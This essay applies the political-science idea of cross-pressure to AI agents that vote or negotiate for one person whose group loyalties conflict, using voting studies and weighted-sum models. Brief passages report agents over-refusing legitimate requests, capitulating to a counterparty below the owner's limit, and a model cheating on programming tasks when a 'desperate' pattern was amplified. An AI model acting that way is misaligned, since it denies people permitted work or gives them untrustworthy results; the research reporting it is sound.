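# Cross-pressure and moderation when the cross-pressured party is an AI agent

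## What cross-pressure is, and who feels it when an AI agent acts for someone

Political scientists call people cross-pressured when the groups they belong to favour opposite choices on the same question. A transport worker is cross-pressured if her union wants a large expansion of the city's transit system and her homeowners' association wants none. The cross-pressure hypothesis, which came out of American research on voting and interest groups in the 1940s and 1950s, holds that people in this position moderate their views or withdraw from politics. The political scientist David Truman added that they also restrain their groups. For example, a union with many homeowners among its members has reason to limit its demands.

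Suppose the worker leaves both memberships to an AI agent, a system that reads, drafts, votes and negotiates toward a goal instead of only answering questions. She is the agent's principal, the person for whom it acts. What does the agent do about the conflict? If many people who belong to both groups delegate in the same way, does anything still restrain the union and the association? The older research addresses both questions for people, but hardly anyone who studies AI agents has considered either.

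### Two kinds of conflict, three responses

In the encyclopedia entry *Cross Pressure*, Frank Pinner defines the term as a social situation in which a person's motives for a decision are incompatible, and he divides it into two kinds. Attitudinal cross-pressure is conflict between a person's own attitudes. Pinner's example is a voter who agrees with one party on foreign policy and prefers its rival on domestic policy. Affiliative cross-pressure is conflict between the groups a person belongs to, as when a voter's friends support one party and her business associates the other. The two often occur together, but someone under attitudinal cross-pressure is trying to act consistently with her beliefs, while someone under affiliative cross-pressure is trying to keep her place among people who matter to her.

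The worker's conflict is affiliative, though it may also be attitudinal if she likes both trains and a quiet street. The difference matters once she delegates her vote to an agent. She can give the agent a profile of her beliefs, but her standing with the neighbours stays with her, and she still meets them after the agent has voted.

Pinner also insists that the pressure come from the real social world. If the union were indifferent to the expansion and the worker only imagined otherwise, she would have an ordinary inner conflict but no cross-pressure. The voting studies of the time could not check this because they relied on what voters reported about their associates. Some people may have escaped the pressure by persuading themselves that all their friends agreed with them.

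Pinner gives three possible responses. The first is withdrawal. The voting studies found that voters under cross-pressure lost interest, decided late, and more often stayed at home. The psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance suggests a second response, in which the person exaggerates her commitment to one side and blocks out whatever supports the other. The worker would become the union's loudest supporter of expansion and stop opening the association's newsletter. The German sociologist Georg Simmel was more hopeful. He thought that each person belongs to many intersecting social circles, and that conflict among them gives her the freedom to choose for herself. The worker might weigh everything carefully and find a solution that neither group had considered, such as running the new line along a disused freight corridor.

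The theory by itself did not predict which of these will happen. Pinner traces the gap to a physical analogy behind the hypothesis, in which pressures from opposite directions cancel and leave the person with little energy for either side. The analogy seemed so obvious that theorists neglected to state when it holds. Pinner supplies two conditions, that the outcome matters emotionally and that it is delayed or uncertain. Even then the hypothesis is close to a tautology, since people who hesitate between two options are by definition not very partial to either. It also does not predict whether a given person's commitment to one side will fall or rise. Pinner suggests that this depends on how much inner conflict the person can tolerate, which varies with personality and probably drops when circumstances are threatening. A list of the worker's memberships is therefore not enough to predict her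 behaviour, and presumably not enough to predict that of her agent, whose training and instructions take the place of personality.

### What the worker's agent could do

Suppose the city council opens a consultation on the expansion, and both groups ask their members to vote on what position to take. The agent can cast the worker's vote in each group and file a comment in her name.

An agent that moderates backs a position between those of the two groups, perhaps a shorter line, in both ballots. An agent that withdraws might delay its vote until the last afternoon, abstain, decline to write the comment, or write two perfunctory sentences where it would usually write two pages. An agent that takes sides endorses one group's position in full, say the union's, and sets the association's aside. This is milder than Festinger's exaggerated commitment, because the agent can endorse the union's plan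 without being more zealous than the union.

An agent that trades loyalties works out what the worker stands to gain through the union, such as steadier work, and what she stands to lose as a homeowner, such as quiet or the value of her house. It then gives up some of one group's cause for the other's at a rate based on those gains and losses. Her net stake is her gain through one loyalty minus her loss through the other. If she values being a good neighbour for its own sake, that counts too. This procedure doesn't favour the middle. If every further mile of track brings her more through her job than she loses at home, the agent will back the largest plan on offer. If, beyond some point, she would lose more than she gains from each further mile, the agent will back a plan that stops there.

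So we can't tell from a single vote which of these an agent is doing. Full support for the union's plan could be side-taking or a trade that came out at the extreme, and support for a shorter line could be moderation or a trade that came out in the middle. Changing the circumstances can help tell them apart. If the planned route is moved onto the worker's own street, a trading agent may change its vote, while an agent that has taken the union's side votes as before. If the union doubles its demand, the midpoint between the groups moves and a moderating agent moves with it, even though the worker's own interests haven't changed.

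The agent might also ask her to decide. If she never answers, that amounts to withdrawal. If she answers, the agent has returned the cross-pressure to the person who originally had it.

Trading also requires some account of what her interests are. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI delegates, which reproduce a person's expressed preferences, from AI trustees, which act in her best interests even where these differ from what she currently prefers. Much of the research on AI representation has graded models as delegates. Developers may ask for a mixture. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the AI company Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want the model to balance a user's immediate desires against her deeper goals and long-term wellbeing. A delegate and a trustee could cast different votes for a worker who sincerely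 tells her agent that she is loyal to both groups.

### Three settings that are easy to confuse

The main case is an agent that acts for one principal whose group memberships conflict. It is easy to confuse with an agent that serves several principals or an agent under pressure from an outsider.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, come nearest to describing the worker's situation. Their principal heads a research group and has an agent manage her correspondence. She supervises students and is also under contract to a funder, and the two roles don't conflict until a student urgently needs her time on the day the funder expects a deliverable. Baum and colleagues argue that she has to address such conflicts in a written agenda that sets priorities among her purposes and states when the agent must check with her. Otherwise the agent follows its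 defaults. In their example, it declines meetings one at a time, each for a decent reason, and by the end of the week the refusals have fallen disproportionately on students.

The transport worker could gradually end up taking sides in the same way. The association meets in the evening and her shifts run late, so after a few months her agent has sat out most of the association's votes without deciding to favour the union. The research-group example is a philosophical illustration involving professional roles, so it shows that this can happen but gives no evidence of how often it does.

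Agents that represent one person in politics already exist. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines personalised "digital twins" that represent a citizen's political preferences and act as intermediaries in democratic processes. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform where a user's agent interviews her, keeps a memory of her views, and joins group deliberations while she is away. The agent writes an opinion for her and ranks statements the group might adopt, and she can correct any of this afterwards. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations and 159 agents. Low and colleagues did not test what happens when the groups a user belongs to disagree with each other.

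Two other studies present language models, the text-trained systems these agents run on, with a person who has two allegiances. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), models judge stories in which someone's social roles clash, and their fixed preferences for certain roles override the facts of the situation. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked models to answer surveys as someone who belongs to two demographic groups, and the answers mostly reflected one group. Both results resemble side-taking, but the models in these studies don't act for anyone.

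An agent that serves several principals has a different problem. If the union and the association shared one agent and each gave it instructions, the conflict would lie between its clients. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the problem as a choice of the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user *i* and wᵢ is that user's priority. Rules about who may overrule whom, and who may see what, limit the actions available. The weights come from outside. In the test of conflicting instructions they follow rank, so when a chief executive orders a halt to a project and an engineer asks to carry on, the right answer is to halt. The worker's agent could use the same sum with one term for each membership, but no chain of command runs between a union and a homeowners' association. The weights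 would have to come from her, and she may not know them.

The remaining setting involves a counterparty, someone the agent deals with whose interests may oppose the principal's. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a used-car sale. The owner asks $15,000 and has told her agent in confidence that she would accept no less than $12,000. A buyer makes a final offer of $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts. Li and Shi call this capitulation. The opposite fault is over-refusal, where an agent declines legitimate requests, such as the owner's request for a summary of her own notes. *Loyal Agents* (2026) tests for similar failures with 10,298 samples in areas including bargaining and financial advice, and *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests for them in personal agents that bargain under a mandate from their owner.

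In all of these cases the principal wants one thing and somebody else wants another, whereas the transport worker is drawn to both. The outward behaviour can still look the same. If a union organiser contacts her agent the night before the ballot, and it votes the union's way because he was the last to press it, an observer will think the agent took a side when it actually gave in. An agent that refuses to touch the subject will seem to have withdrawn under cross-pressure, when it might equally have refused for a principal who felt no conflict.

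Most of the evidence on AI agents and divided interests comes from studies of agents that have several principals or face a counterparty. No published experiment appears to give an agent a single principal whose two group loyalties conflict, so those results apply to the worker's case only by inference.

### Feeling a pull, as a question about behaviour

People under cross-pressure feel torn. We don't know whether a language model feels anything, but both questions about the worker's agent depend only on whether the conflict changes what the agent does.

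In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model, through its behaviour alone. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him, telling it not to base the rating on the essay. The ratings still moved toward the position the model had just argued. They moved further when the prompt gave the model a nominal choice of which essay to write, as also happens in human experiments on cognitive dissonance. Lehr and colleagues state that this is not evidence of consciousness and that such behaviour does not require it. A commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, rejects even the psychological vocabulary, because seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers. The two papers disagree about why the ratings shifted, but an agent's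 principal would have to deal with such a shift whatever its cause.

Evidence from inside a model also supports this. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as desperation and calm. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced the cheating. Anthropic says these results don't settle whether the model has experiences.

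Baum and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophical work on human control of machines, say that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. This criterion can be applied to the worker's agent by deleting the homeowners' association from the worker's profile and checking whether the agent votes differently. If its vote does not change on any ballot, the association did not influence its votes.

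A trading agent can easily meet that low standard, because it includes both memberships in its sum. The cross-pressure hypothesis makes the stronger claim that, in people, the conflict itself has effects, such as a late decision or a half-hearted vote, that neither membership would produce alone. Looking for such effects in an agent would require comparing its work for the transport worker with its work for a union member who rents and for a homeowner who never joined a union.

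## The case that overlapping loyalties moderate: Lazarsfeld, Truman and Lipset

The cross-pressure hypothesis goes back to Georg Simmel's 1908 essay on intersecting social circles. Simmel used "circle" for any social grouping, chosen or inherited, from a family to a whole community. As *Cross Pressure* recounts, he thought the choices a person makes where her circles conflict set her apart from everyone else. He admitted that the conflict could also inhibit people, and that a few broke down under it. Simmel offered no measurements, but American sociologists supplied them in the 1940s by interviewing the same voters repeatedly during an election campaign.

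### Erie County, 1940

In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term as president against the Republican Wendell Willkie. A research team led by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld spent the campaign in Erie County, Ohio. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (2025) explain in *H επιλογή του πολίτη*, the authorised Greek translation of their 1944 book *The People's Choice*, that they wanted to watch opinions form, which an ordinary poll cannot show because it questions each person only once.

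According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), interviewers visited every fourth house in a county of about 43,000 people, and the team drew four matched samples of 600 from some 3,000 residents. The team interviewed one sample, the panel, every month from May to November. It interviewed each of the other three once more, in July, August or October, to check whether repeated questioning was changing the panel's answers, and found that it made little difference.

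In October, 42 percent of the panel members who had chosen a party intended to vote Democratic, and in November 41 percent of those who voted did so. Two polls of different people would have shown this small net change but missed how many individuals had moved. The team questioned the same 483 people both times and found that only 418 of them had done what they said they would do.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues looked for six kinds of cross-pressure. In Erie County, Protestants and better-off people leaned Republican, while Catholics and poorer people leaned Democratic, so a rich Catholic or a poor Protestant belonged to one group that leaned Republican and another that leaned Democratic.

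| Conflict between | Who counted as cross-pressured |
|---|---|
| Religion and economic status | Poorer Protestants and better-off Catholics |
| Occupation and class identification | Manual workers who identified with business, and office workers who identified with labour |
| Vote in 1936 and vote in 1940 | People who switched parties, mostly from Roosevelt to Willkie |
| Voter and family | People with a relative who disagreed or was undecided |
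| Voter and associates | People who saw those around them moving to the other party |
| Voting intention and a campaign issue | Republicans who wanted a president with experience in government, and Democrats who wanted one with experience in business |

Each of the six cross-pressures was associated with a later decision, and disagreement in the family delayed people most. Lazarsfeld and colleagues give two reasons for the delay. These voters had good grounds for choosing either candidate, so the choice was hard. Some also waited for something to resolve the conflict. A man who disagreed with his family might hope to persuade his relatives before November, or might give them every chance to persuade him.

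Interest in the election fell as the number of cross-pressures rose. The team argued that people who are about equally attracted to and repelled by a course of action tend to change the subject, escaping the conflict by deciding that it doesn't matter much.

Low interest and cross-pressure together greatly delayed voters' decisions. Among very interested voters with at most one cross-pressure, three quarters knew in May how they would vote, and only 7 percent waited until the last weeks. Among less interested voters with two or three cross-pressures, a quarter knew in May and a third waited until the last weeks. Very interested voters with several cross-pressures decided at about the same time as less interested voters with few, so neither factor was clearly stronger.

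The evidence on non-voting is less direct, because it ties non-voting to interest, and to cross-pressure only through interest. In the figures Lowery and De Fleur reproduce, 4 percent of very interested people failed to vote, against 22 percent of the moderately interested and 73 percent of those with no interest. Few non-voters seem to have been undecided between the candidates on election day. In October nearly two thirds of them already did not intend to vote, and only 7 percent meant to vote but had not chosen a candidate. About half of that 7 percent, roughly three people, stayed at home because they liked or disliked both candidates equally. If cross-pressure kept others from voting, it probably did so by making them lose interest well before election day.

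The direction of causation is also somewhat uncertain. The team asked about class identification in November, after the vote, and about associates and the campaign issue in October. Someone who chose Willkie in May had months to start seeing her friends as moving toward him too, so the link between cross-pressure and late decisions could just as easily have arisen because early decisions removed cross-pressures. Cross-pressure between religion and economic status was also associated with later decisions, and that measure largely avoids the problem because few people change either during a campaign.

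The larger limitation is that a voter torn between Roosevelt and Willkie could not vote for a compromise, so the study could find withdrawal but had almost no way to find moderation. The closest evidence is in Pinner's summary of the voting research, which reports that cross-pressured voters tended to split their tickets, choosing candidates of different parties for different offices. The Erie team sorted voters into six categories by religion, economic status and residence. In the most Republican category, which included rich Protestant farmers, 74 percent voted Republican, and in the most Democratic category, which included Catholic labourers in the county's main town, 17 percent did. The two middle categories were more evenly divided, with 61 and 44 percent voting Republican, but each voter still picked one candidate.

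### Elmira, 1948

Berelson, Lazarsfeld and William McPhee followed another panel through the 1948 election in Elmira, New York. The Erie study had dealt mainly with broad strata such as classes, religions, and town and country. Their book *Voting* (1954) put more weight on pressure from friends, family and co-workers. On this account, being a Catholic affects a woman's vote because of what the Catholics she knows think and talk about, and she feels a conflict because she wants to go on belonging among people who disagree. Oberschall (2022), in *Paul Lazarsfeld’s Understanding of the 1948 Electoral World and 2020*, quotes the book's view that the principal agents of influence are "ordinary family, friends and co-workers".

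The Erie results had already suggested this. Family disagreement caused the longest delays in deciding how to vote, and personal contact could override a settled intention. Six panel members said in October that they would not vote but then did. All six voted Republican and explained that a party worker had called on them at the last moment.

The shift also changes who counts as cross-pressured. A rich Catholic whose relatives and friends are all Democrats belongs to conflicting strata but faces no conflict among the people close to him. Most people in Elmira were similarly free of such conflict. Oberschall reports that Republicans and Democrats there had mostly friends and co-workers from their own party, and that people seldom voiced political differences in private conversation. He finds that small social circles have changed little since. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 63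 percent of consistent conservatives and 49 percent of consistent liberals said most of their close friends shared their political views. If cross-pressure works mainly through personal associates, it affects only a minority of voters. It may still be important, because a minority can decide an election or a union ballot.

*Cross Pressure* also reports that cross-pressured voters in Elmira tended to resolve the conflict by siding with whichever party or policy was dominant in the community. This suggests that a transport worker would drift toward the association on a street of homeowners, but toward the union in a neighbourhood of union families.

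### Truman on why leaders hold back

David Truman's *The Governmental Process* (1951), a study of interest groups, examines how overlapping membership affects the groups themselves. Truman starts from the fact that hardly anyone belongs to only one group. The members of a transport union also own houses, pay taxes and attend churches, and no group has their full loyalty.

A group's influence depends in part on its cohesion. A union president who tells the city council that 10,000 workers want a new line is persuasive only as long as the workers don't contradict her. If the union demands something that hurts many of its members as homeowners, some will object at meetings, others will stop volunteering or paying dues, and a few will leave and say why. The council will hear that the union is split. Leaders who foresee this will choose a demand that most members can live with, perhaps a shorter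 line or a route under the main road. Multiple membership thus restrains groups from what Pinner's entry calls "extreme and uncompromising stands".

The restraint can be hard to see because it works through what leaders expect. If the union never proposes the largest plan, its homeowning members never have to choose between the union and the association. A survey would then find no cross-pressure among them, possibly because Truman's mechanism was working.

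The argument depends on leaders knowing roughly what other groups their members belong to, leaders needing those members, and members having some way to make trouble. If every transport worker has to join a union and its leaders never face a contested election, those leaders have much less to fear from members who are also homeowners.

### Lipset on stable democracy

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset applied the idea to whole countries, asking which social conditions go with stable democracy. One of his answers was that people's politically relevant affiliations should cut across one another. People who oppose each other over religion may then be allies in a dispute over class or region. If all three divide a population along the same line, each dispute adds to the bitterness of the others.

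Lipset's example of a cross-pressured individual is a working-class Catholic in 1950s Germany, whose church pulls him toward the Christian Democrats and whose class pulls him toward the Social Democrats. He will probably vote Christian Democratic, but he is much more tolerant of the Social Democrats than the average middle-class Catholic is. The conflict makes him less hostile to the other party without moving him to a position between the two. Lipset's claim is mainly about this drop in intensity, which matters for democracy because elections work only if the losers can tolerate losing.

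For contrast, Lipset points to miners, sailors, lumbermen and longshoremen, who live largely among their workmates and whose surroundings all push them the same way. They overwhelmingly support the more left-wing parties. Dangerous work and insecure pay might explain some of that support apart from their isolation, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Austria before the Second World War is a more telling case because the isolation there was deliberate. Catholics and Socialists each built social and economic organisations that let followers live their whole lives with little contact with the other camp. Lipset thought that parties that shield their followers from cross-pressure in this way undermine democracy. Lazarsfeld had grown up in Austria, where parliamentary government ended in 1933.

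The Austrian case also reveals a gap in Truman's argument. A leader can moderate her demands to keep members who have other loyalties, but she can also try to stop members from forming those loyalties. A union that runs its own newspaper, sports clubs and housing estates has less reason to worry about its members' loyalty to a homeowners' association.

Lipset found something like Truman's restraint in large political parties. The British Conservatives and the American Republicans needed many votes from manual workers, so they had to avoid antagonising them. Partly for this reason, he preferred two-party systems to systems of many parties, where each party can prosper by appealing to a single group. He also favoured federalism, provided that provincial boundaries did not follow religious or linguistic ones. He added that such arrangements matter much less than the underlying social structure.

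Lipset's evidence consists mostly of comparisons between countries, which he calls preliminary. In a footnote, he reports polling figures that seem to count against the related idea that voluntary associations support democracy. Between 40 and 50 percent of adults belonged to such associations in the United States, Britain, Sweden, France and Germany, and the rate was no lower in France and Germany, the less stable democracies. These figures don't refute the cross-pressure argument, because it depends on whether a person's memberships pull in different directions, which membership rates don't measure.

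In a 1954 chapter, *The Psychology of Voting*, Lipset and his colleagues argued that lower-class people face more cross-pressure because they hear one set of views from those around them and another from mass media that the upper class controls, while upper-class people hear much the same views from both. Cross-pressure therefore weakens the commitment of people who might challenge the existing distribution of power more than that of people who benefit from it. If that is right, some of the stability Lipset valued disadvantaged the people with the most to gain from change. The Elmira finding that torn voters drift toward the dominant opinion is consistent with this argument.

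### Two claims that can come apart

Lazarsfeld's claim is about people and Truman's is about organisations. Either could be true while the other is false. Lipset used both, and they fit together well enough that they are easy to treat as one claim.

Suppose 300 of a union's 1,000 members own houses near a proposed line and respond as the cross-pressured voters in Erie County did. They lose interest, put off thinking about the matter and skip the meeting. The other 700 then endorse the largest plan on offer with almost no dissent. The claim about individuals holds for all 300, but their absence has made the union more extreme.

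Now suppose that none of the 300 feels torn. Each opposes the line, says so loudly and threatens to resign, so the leaders cut back the plan to keep them. The group claim then holds even though no individual has moderated or withdrawn.

The main finding from Erie County fits poorly with Truman's argument, because his leaders respond to members who might cause trouble, and people who have stopped paying attention cause very little. The two claims support each other best when cross-pressured people stay involved but become less zealous, like Lipset's German Catholic. A union with many such members would have to take them into account, and a leader who wanted a fight would find fewer volunteers.

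### What an agent could inherit

Lazarsfeld, Truman and Lipset did not write about AI, so their view extends to AI agents only by inference. That inference depends on what produces the restraint, and Lipset gives two possible causes. He writes that conflicting affiliations "reduce the emotion and aggressiveness involved in political choice", and that people under conflicting pulls have "an interest in reducing the intensity of political conflict".

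An agent may have no emotion for the conflict to reduce, but its principal keeps her interests when she delegates. If the new line would take part of the transport worker's garden, she loses that land whether she or her agent casts the vote. An agent that represents her faithfully therefore has the same reason she had to resist the union's largest plan. That reason comes from the loss of her land, so it applies even if the agent feels no discomfort about opposing the union.

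Truman's argument carries over even more easily because it doesn't depend on how members feel. If all 300 homeowners delegate to faithful agents, the union's leaders still face up to 300 votes against a plan that would leave those members worse off, and perhaps 300 resignations. The leaders therefore have as much reason as before to offer a shorter line.

The agents might restrain the union more than the members did. Many cross-pressured people in Erie County responded to their conflict by losing interest in the election, and in a union that response leaves decisions to the most extreme members. An agent can read every notice, attend every meeting and vote on every motion. The homeowners' mixed interests would then count in every decision, instead of only those the homeowners turned up for.

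This is the most hopeful version of the inference, but it covers only the part of the human response that interests can explain. In Erie County, disagreement within the family delayed voters' decisions more than any other cross-pressure, and a good part of that delay probably came from wanting to get along with people they saw every day. The agent has no relatives to placate, so it can take account of that wish only if the worker counts peace at home among her interests and the agent knows it.

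Lipset's German Catholic votes against the Social Democrats, but if a Social Democratic government would raise his wages, he stands to gain from their winning. His tolerance of the party may rest partly on that. An agent acting for him would have the same reason to treat the Social Democrats as tolerable opponents if it knew what he earned.

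## The case that an optimizing agent only trades loyalties

A faithful agent voting on the transport worker's behalf takes on her conflicting interests, but these don't always favour a compromise. An agent that maximises them only trades one loyalty against the other and has no separate tendency toward moderation. It takes a middle position only when that best serves her interests overall.

The simplest way to add them up is a weighted sum, which Yang and colleagues use for an agent with several users. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that weighted sums are popular because, once the weights are known, they turn a problem with several objectives into an ordinary problem with one score. Weighted sums can also produce very lopsided choices.

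### One worker, several ways of adding up

Let x be the size of the expansion, from 0 for no new track to 1 for the union's full plan. The worker's interests as a union member have a weight of 0.55, and her interests as a homeowner have a weight of 0.45. These weights are invented, but they represent both how much she has at stake through each membership and how much she cares about it. The arithmetic is the same for any other weights.

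Suppose first that each mile of track matters as much to her as the one before. Her benefit through the union is then x and her benefit as a homeowner is 1 − x, so the total is

0.55x + 0.45(1 − x) = 0.45 + 0.10x.

This total rises until x = 1, so the agent backs the full plan, which is worth 0.55 to her against 0.45 for no line. The difference of 0.10 is her net stake. If she moves to a desk job that depends less on new track, and the union weight falls to 0.49, the total becomes 0.51 − 0.02x and the agent backs building no line. A small change in her circumstances has moved the agent from one extreme to the other. A middling plan is as good as both extremes only when the weight is exactly 0.5, and then every plan is equally good.

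*Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) proves a general version of this last point. For almost every set of weights, all the options that maximize the weighted sum give the same trade-off between the objectives. With two objectives, there are at most countably many exceptional weight ratios, and the worker's case has just one. Her chosen trade-off is extreme because she gives up homeowner benefit for union benefit at a constant rate, though the theorem doesn't require it to be extreme. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to produce extreme solutions, which makes them risky when nobody knows the shape of the trade-off in advance.

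Her interests may not be linear, however. If the line falls slightly short of the union's plan, she may lose very little work, and a short stretch of track on the far side of town may hardly bother her at home. Suppose that her loss through each membership grows with the square of the distance from what that membership favours. The agent then maximises

−0.55(1 − x)² − 0.45x².

The peak comes where a little more track would gain her as much through the union as she would lose at home. There, 0.55(1 − x) = 0.45x, so x = 0.55. If the union weight falls to 0.49, the agent moves to 0.49. It is no more inclined to compromise than the agent with the linear total, because both maximise her interests and only the shape of those interests differs.

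A third method multiplies the benefits instead of adding them. It comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, which predicts how parties divide the gains from an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as bargainers, each with a weight equal to the person's confidence in it. The analogy suits the worker because her conflict is also between parts of one person who can act only as a whole. With linear benefits and her two weights, the agent maximises

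x^0.55 × (1 − x)^0.45.

This product also peaks at x = 0.55. At either extreme one factor is zero, so the product is zero, and the agent therefore never leaves one loyalty with nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when there are two basic options and the fallback is the worst result for each side, the bargain matches a lottery in which each side gets its favourite option with probability equal to its weight.

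Strictly, each factor measures the benefit above a fallback, which is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. The product above sets that fallback at zero for both loyalties. If the city would otherwise run extra buses that gave the worker 0.2 of the benefit through her union and nothing as a homeowner, the bargain would move to 0.64. A bad enough fallback can even put the product's maximum at an extreme. If failing to agree meant a motorway through her street, leaving her a full point worse off as a homeowner than the full plan would, the agent would back the full plan. No actual bargaining takes place inside one person, so someone has to choose the fallback, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that it is unclear how.

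The product has one practical advantage over the sum because it gives the same answer whatever units each loyalty is measured in. To add the worker's interests, the agent must value an extra shift and a neighbour's goodwill on a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still conclude, tentatively, that for moral uncertainty the bargaining approach is worse overall than at least one version of the weighted sum.

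The agent could also follow a strict priority order, serving her interests as a union member first and using her interests as a homeowner only to break ties. Every extra mile of track helps her at least slightly as a union member, so no ties arise and the agent backs the full plan whatever weight each interest has. If track beyond 0.8 made no difference to her work, her interest as a homeowner would break the tie and the agent would stop at 0.8. Some language models choose between social roles in a way that resembles a priority order.

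| How the agent combines her interests | Position at union weight 0.55 | Position at union weight 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, linear interests | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, squared losses | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Weighted Nash product, fallback at zero | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Strict priority for the union | 1 | 1 |

A priority order is a rule for taking sides, because it sets no rate for exchanging one loyalty for the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar rule, under which a person simply acts on the moral theory she finds most credible. They object that it ignores the size of the stakes. If she has 51 percent confidence in a theory on which an option is slightly better, and 49 percent in one on which it is enormously worse, she must still choose it under the rule. An agent that always put the union first would likewise give up the worker's house for one extra shift a year.

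Trading and moderation are therefore not opposites. An agent that trades will moderate when its principal's interests have the right shape.

An agent that maximizes a linear weighted sum will still choose a compromise if it serves both loyalties well enough. Suppose planners find a disused freight corridor that would give the worker 0.7 of the full benefit through her union and 0.7 as a homeowner. Its total is 0.7 at any weights, against 0.55 for the full plan, so the agent backs it as long as the union weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the corridor offered only 0.5 on each side, the agent would prefer the full plan. A trading agent therefore has a reason to look for solutions of the kind Simmel hoped for, but no reason to choose a midpoint when it can't find one.

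### Low effort without discomfort

The cross-pressured voters of Erie County lost interest in the election, which Lazarsfeld and colleagues explained partly as an escape from conflict. An agent that feels no conflict could also disengage, because its principal has little to gain on balance.

Return to linear interests and a choice between the full plan and no line. The agent can put effort e, from 0 to 1, into winning support for the plan. Suppose that each unit of effort raises the chance of success by the same amount, that full effort guarantees success, and that effort costs ke²/2, where k sets how expensive it is. The agent maximises

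0.10e − ke²/2,

which peaks at e = 0.10/k, or at the cap of 1 if that figure is higher. At k = 1 it makes an effort of 0.10. Compare an agent for a union member who rents and cares only about the line. Her stake is 1, so at the same cost her agent makes an effort of 1. The divided worker gets a tenth of the work, perhaps two perfunctory sentences where the renter gets two pages, although neither agent is torn.

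The difference disappears when tasks take little effort. At k = 0.1, both agents reach the cap and write equally thorough comments. This matters because AI agents can read and write with very little effort. A person who has little to gain on balance may reasonably skip a three-hour meeting, but her agent could still attend. The agent would still cut back on tasks that burden the worker, such as those that require the worker to answer questions or pay a fee.

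Withdrawal also depends on which options are on the ballot. With squared losses, the full plan is again worth only 0.10 more to her than no line. But a plan of size 0.55 is worth about 0.30 more, so at k = 1 her agent would work three times as hard for it as for the full plan. Voters in Erie County had no compromise candidate to work for, which may partly explain why cross-pressure there was associated with low interest.

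An experiment could therefore mislead if it compared the agent's work for the divided homeowner only with its work for undivided members, because low effort for her might reflect her small net stake. The experiment would also need an undivided principal with an equally small stake, such as a renter whose job depends only slightly on the line. If the agent worked less hard for the homeowner than for this renter, the conflict would be a more likely cause.

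### Two extreme votes that average to the middle

Suppose the city also proposes to allow apartment blocks near the new stations. The union supports them because more residents mean more passengers, while the association opposes them. On the rail line, the worker's interests as a union member have a weight of 0.8 and her interests as a homeowner have a weight of 0.2. On the apartments, the weights are reversed. With linear interests, her agent fully supports the line (a position of 1) and fully opposes the apartments (a position of 0). These positions average 0.5, although neither is moderate.

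Political scientists have argued for years about whether American moderates hold centrist views or a mix of very liberal and very conservative ones. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015) criticises the common practice of summarising a voter's answers to many policy questions as one score on a left–right scale. A voter with one very liberal view and one very conservative view can get the same middling score as a voter with two centrist views. Broockman proposes looking at each issue separately.

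Broockman surveyed Americans on 12 issues, including health care, guns and taxes. Each question offered seven concrete policies numbered 1 to 7, with the typical Democratic position at 3, a moderate policy at 4 and the typical Republican position at 5. On the typical issue, about 45 percent of people chose a policy more extreme than either party's typical position (1, 2, 6 or 7), and only 18 percent chose the moderate policy. People with middling scores on a standard ideological scale were no more likely than others to choose moderate policies.

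People have fairly stable views on particular issues, but those views often don't line up from one issue to the next. Broockman put the same questions to 515 people twice and found an average correlation of 0.56 between answers on the same issue and 0.13 between answers on different issues. If answers were just noisy signs of an underlying ideology, someone's two answers on abortion should have agreed about as weakly as her answers on abortion and on taxes. The result is evidence against the objection that people answer surveys carelessly and that averaging many answers removes the noise and reveals a truly moderate voter.

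Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, found instead that most people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers are genuine centrists. They used a statistical model to separate genuine centrists from inattentive respondents and from people whose views don't fit a left–right scale. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, dispute the method because the model lets people on the scale differ from one another but assumes that everyone who doesn't fit it shares a single pattern of views. Many people who fit neither the scale nor that pattern therefore end up on the scale, often near its middle.

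Broockman and Lauderdale tested this on simulated respondents whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated to one another. The model classified 75 percent of them as fitting the left–right scale and 44 percent as moderates. It classified only 18 percent of simulated respondents with a consistent ideology as moderates, although the two groups held moderate views on individual issues equally often. The simulations don't prove that real centrists are rare. Broockman's survey is better evidence on that because it offered people moderate policies to choose, although its results depend on how he wrote the seven options. More recently, Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party, and most self-described moderates did not describe a centrist one, according to the newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026).

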